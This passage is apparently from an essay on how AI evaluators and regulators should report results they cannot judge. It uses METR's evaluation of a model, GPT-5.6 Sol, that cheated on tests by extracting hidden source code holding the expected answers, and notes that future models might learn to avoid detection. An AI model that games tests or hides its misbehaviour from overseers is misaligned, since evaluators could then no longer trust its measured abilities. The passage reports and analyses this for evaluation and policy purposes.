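METR faced a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often in these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A run like this does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. In its report of June 26, METR (2026) gives a result for each way of counting such runs:

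| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A validator has the same three choices with unjudged cases, but here the highest result is at least 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, so it withheld a figure for the time horizon. It still used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the question that mattered for safety, and provisionally concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and would not fully automate AI research.

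The cautious way to count unclear cases depends on which error the validator is worried about. A hospital worries that a medical program is less able than it seems, so it should count unclear cases as failures. Someone who worries that a model is dangerously capable should count them as successes. METR's standard method guards against wrongly claiming that a model has an ability, but not against wrongly ruling one out.

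METR writes that the public should not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI supplied some of the indirect evidence, and its legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions. METR found some of the model's misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

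In November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The range states the uncertainty clearly, but METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had considered most useful. Knauf and colleagues wanted readers to interpret a result in light of the questions and scoring behind it, which outsiders can't do here.

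### "Cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On September 1, OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level in *Path to Astra*.

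The August statement treated unjudged behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI could restrict work on Astra without first knowing whether it was that capable, and if it wasn't, the pause would have caused some delay. Such a model could do so much harm that this rule was sensible even if Astra was unlikely to be that capable.

But "cannot rule out" gives no probability. A company can say it whether it thinks the chance is 2% or 90%, and no later finding could prove the statement wrong. The September decision therefore does not show that OpenAI had judged the risk accurately in August. If OpenAI had given a probability, such as 60% for Critical capability, that would have supported the same controls, and others could have compared such estimates with later findings across many models.

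### What the law requires

European law already requires parts of the model statement. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer's instructions must state the device's purpose, its intended patients and users, how well it performs, what risks remain and what limits apply to its use. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the intended purpose, the accuracy they tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The people who oversee such a system must also be able to understand its limitations and disregard its output. The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. Under rules already in force, developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations.

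In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears or approves many medical devices for stated uses, and manufacturers may not promote them for others. Doctors may generally use a device in other ways if they think it will help a patient. A statement of permitted use therefore restricts what the manufacturer may claim, but hospitals have to enforce it themselves.

Neither European law expressly requires a manufacturer to report how many test cases no expert could judge. The maker of the antibiotic program could drop the 20 unjudged cases, report an accuracy of 0.90 and name all adults with suspected infections as the program's intended patients. A regulator could object that the maker knew of a circumstance that affects accuracy, since 17 of the 20 cases were rare ones. That objection would be harder to make against a company whose test forms did not let experts record that they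 could not judge a case.
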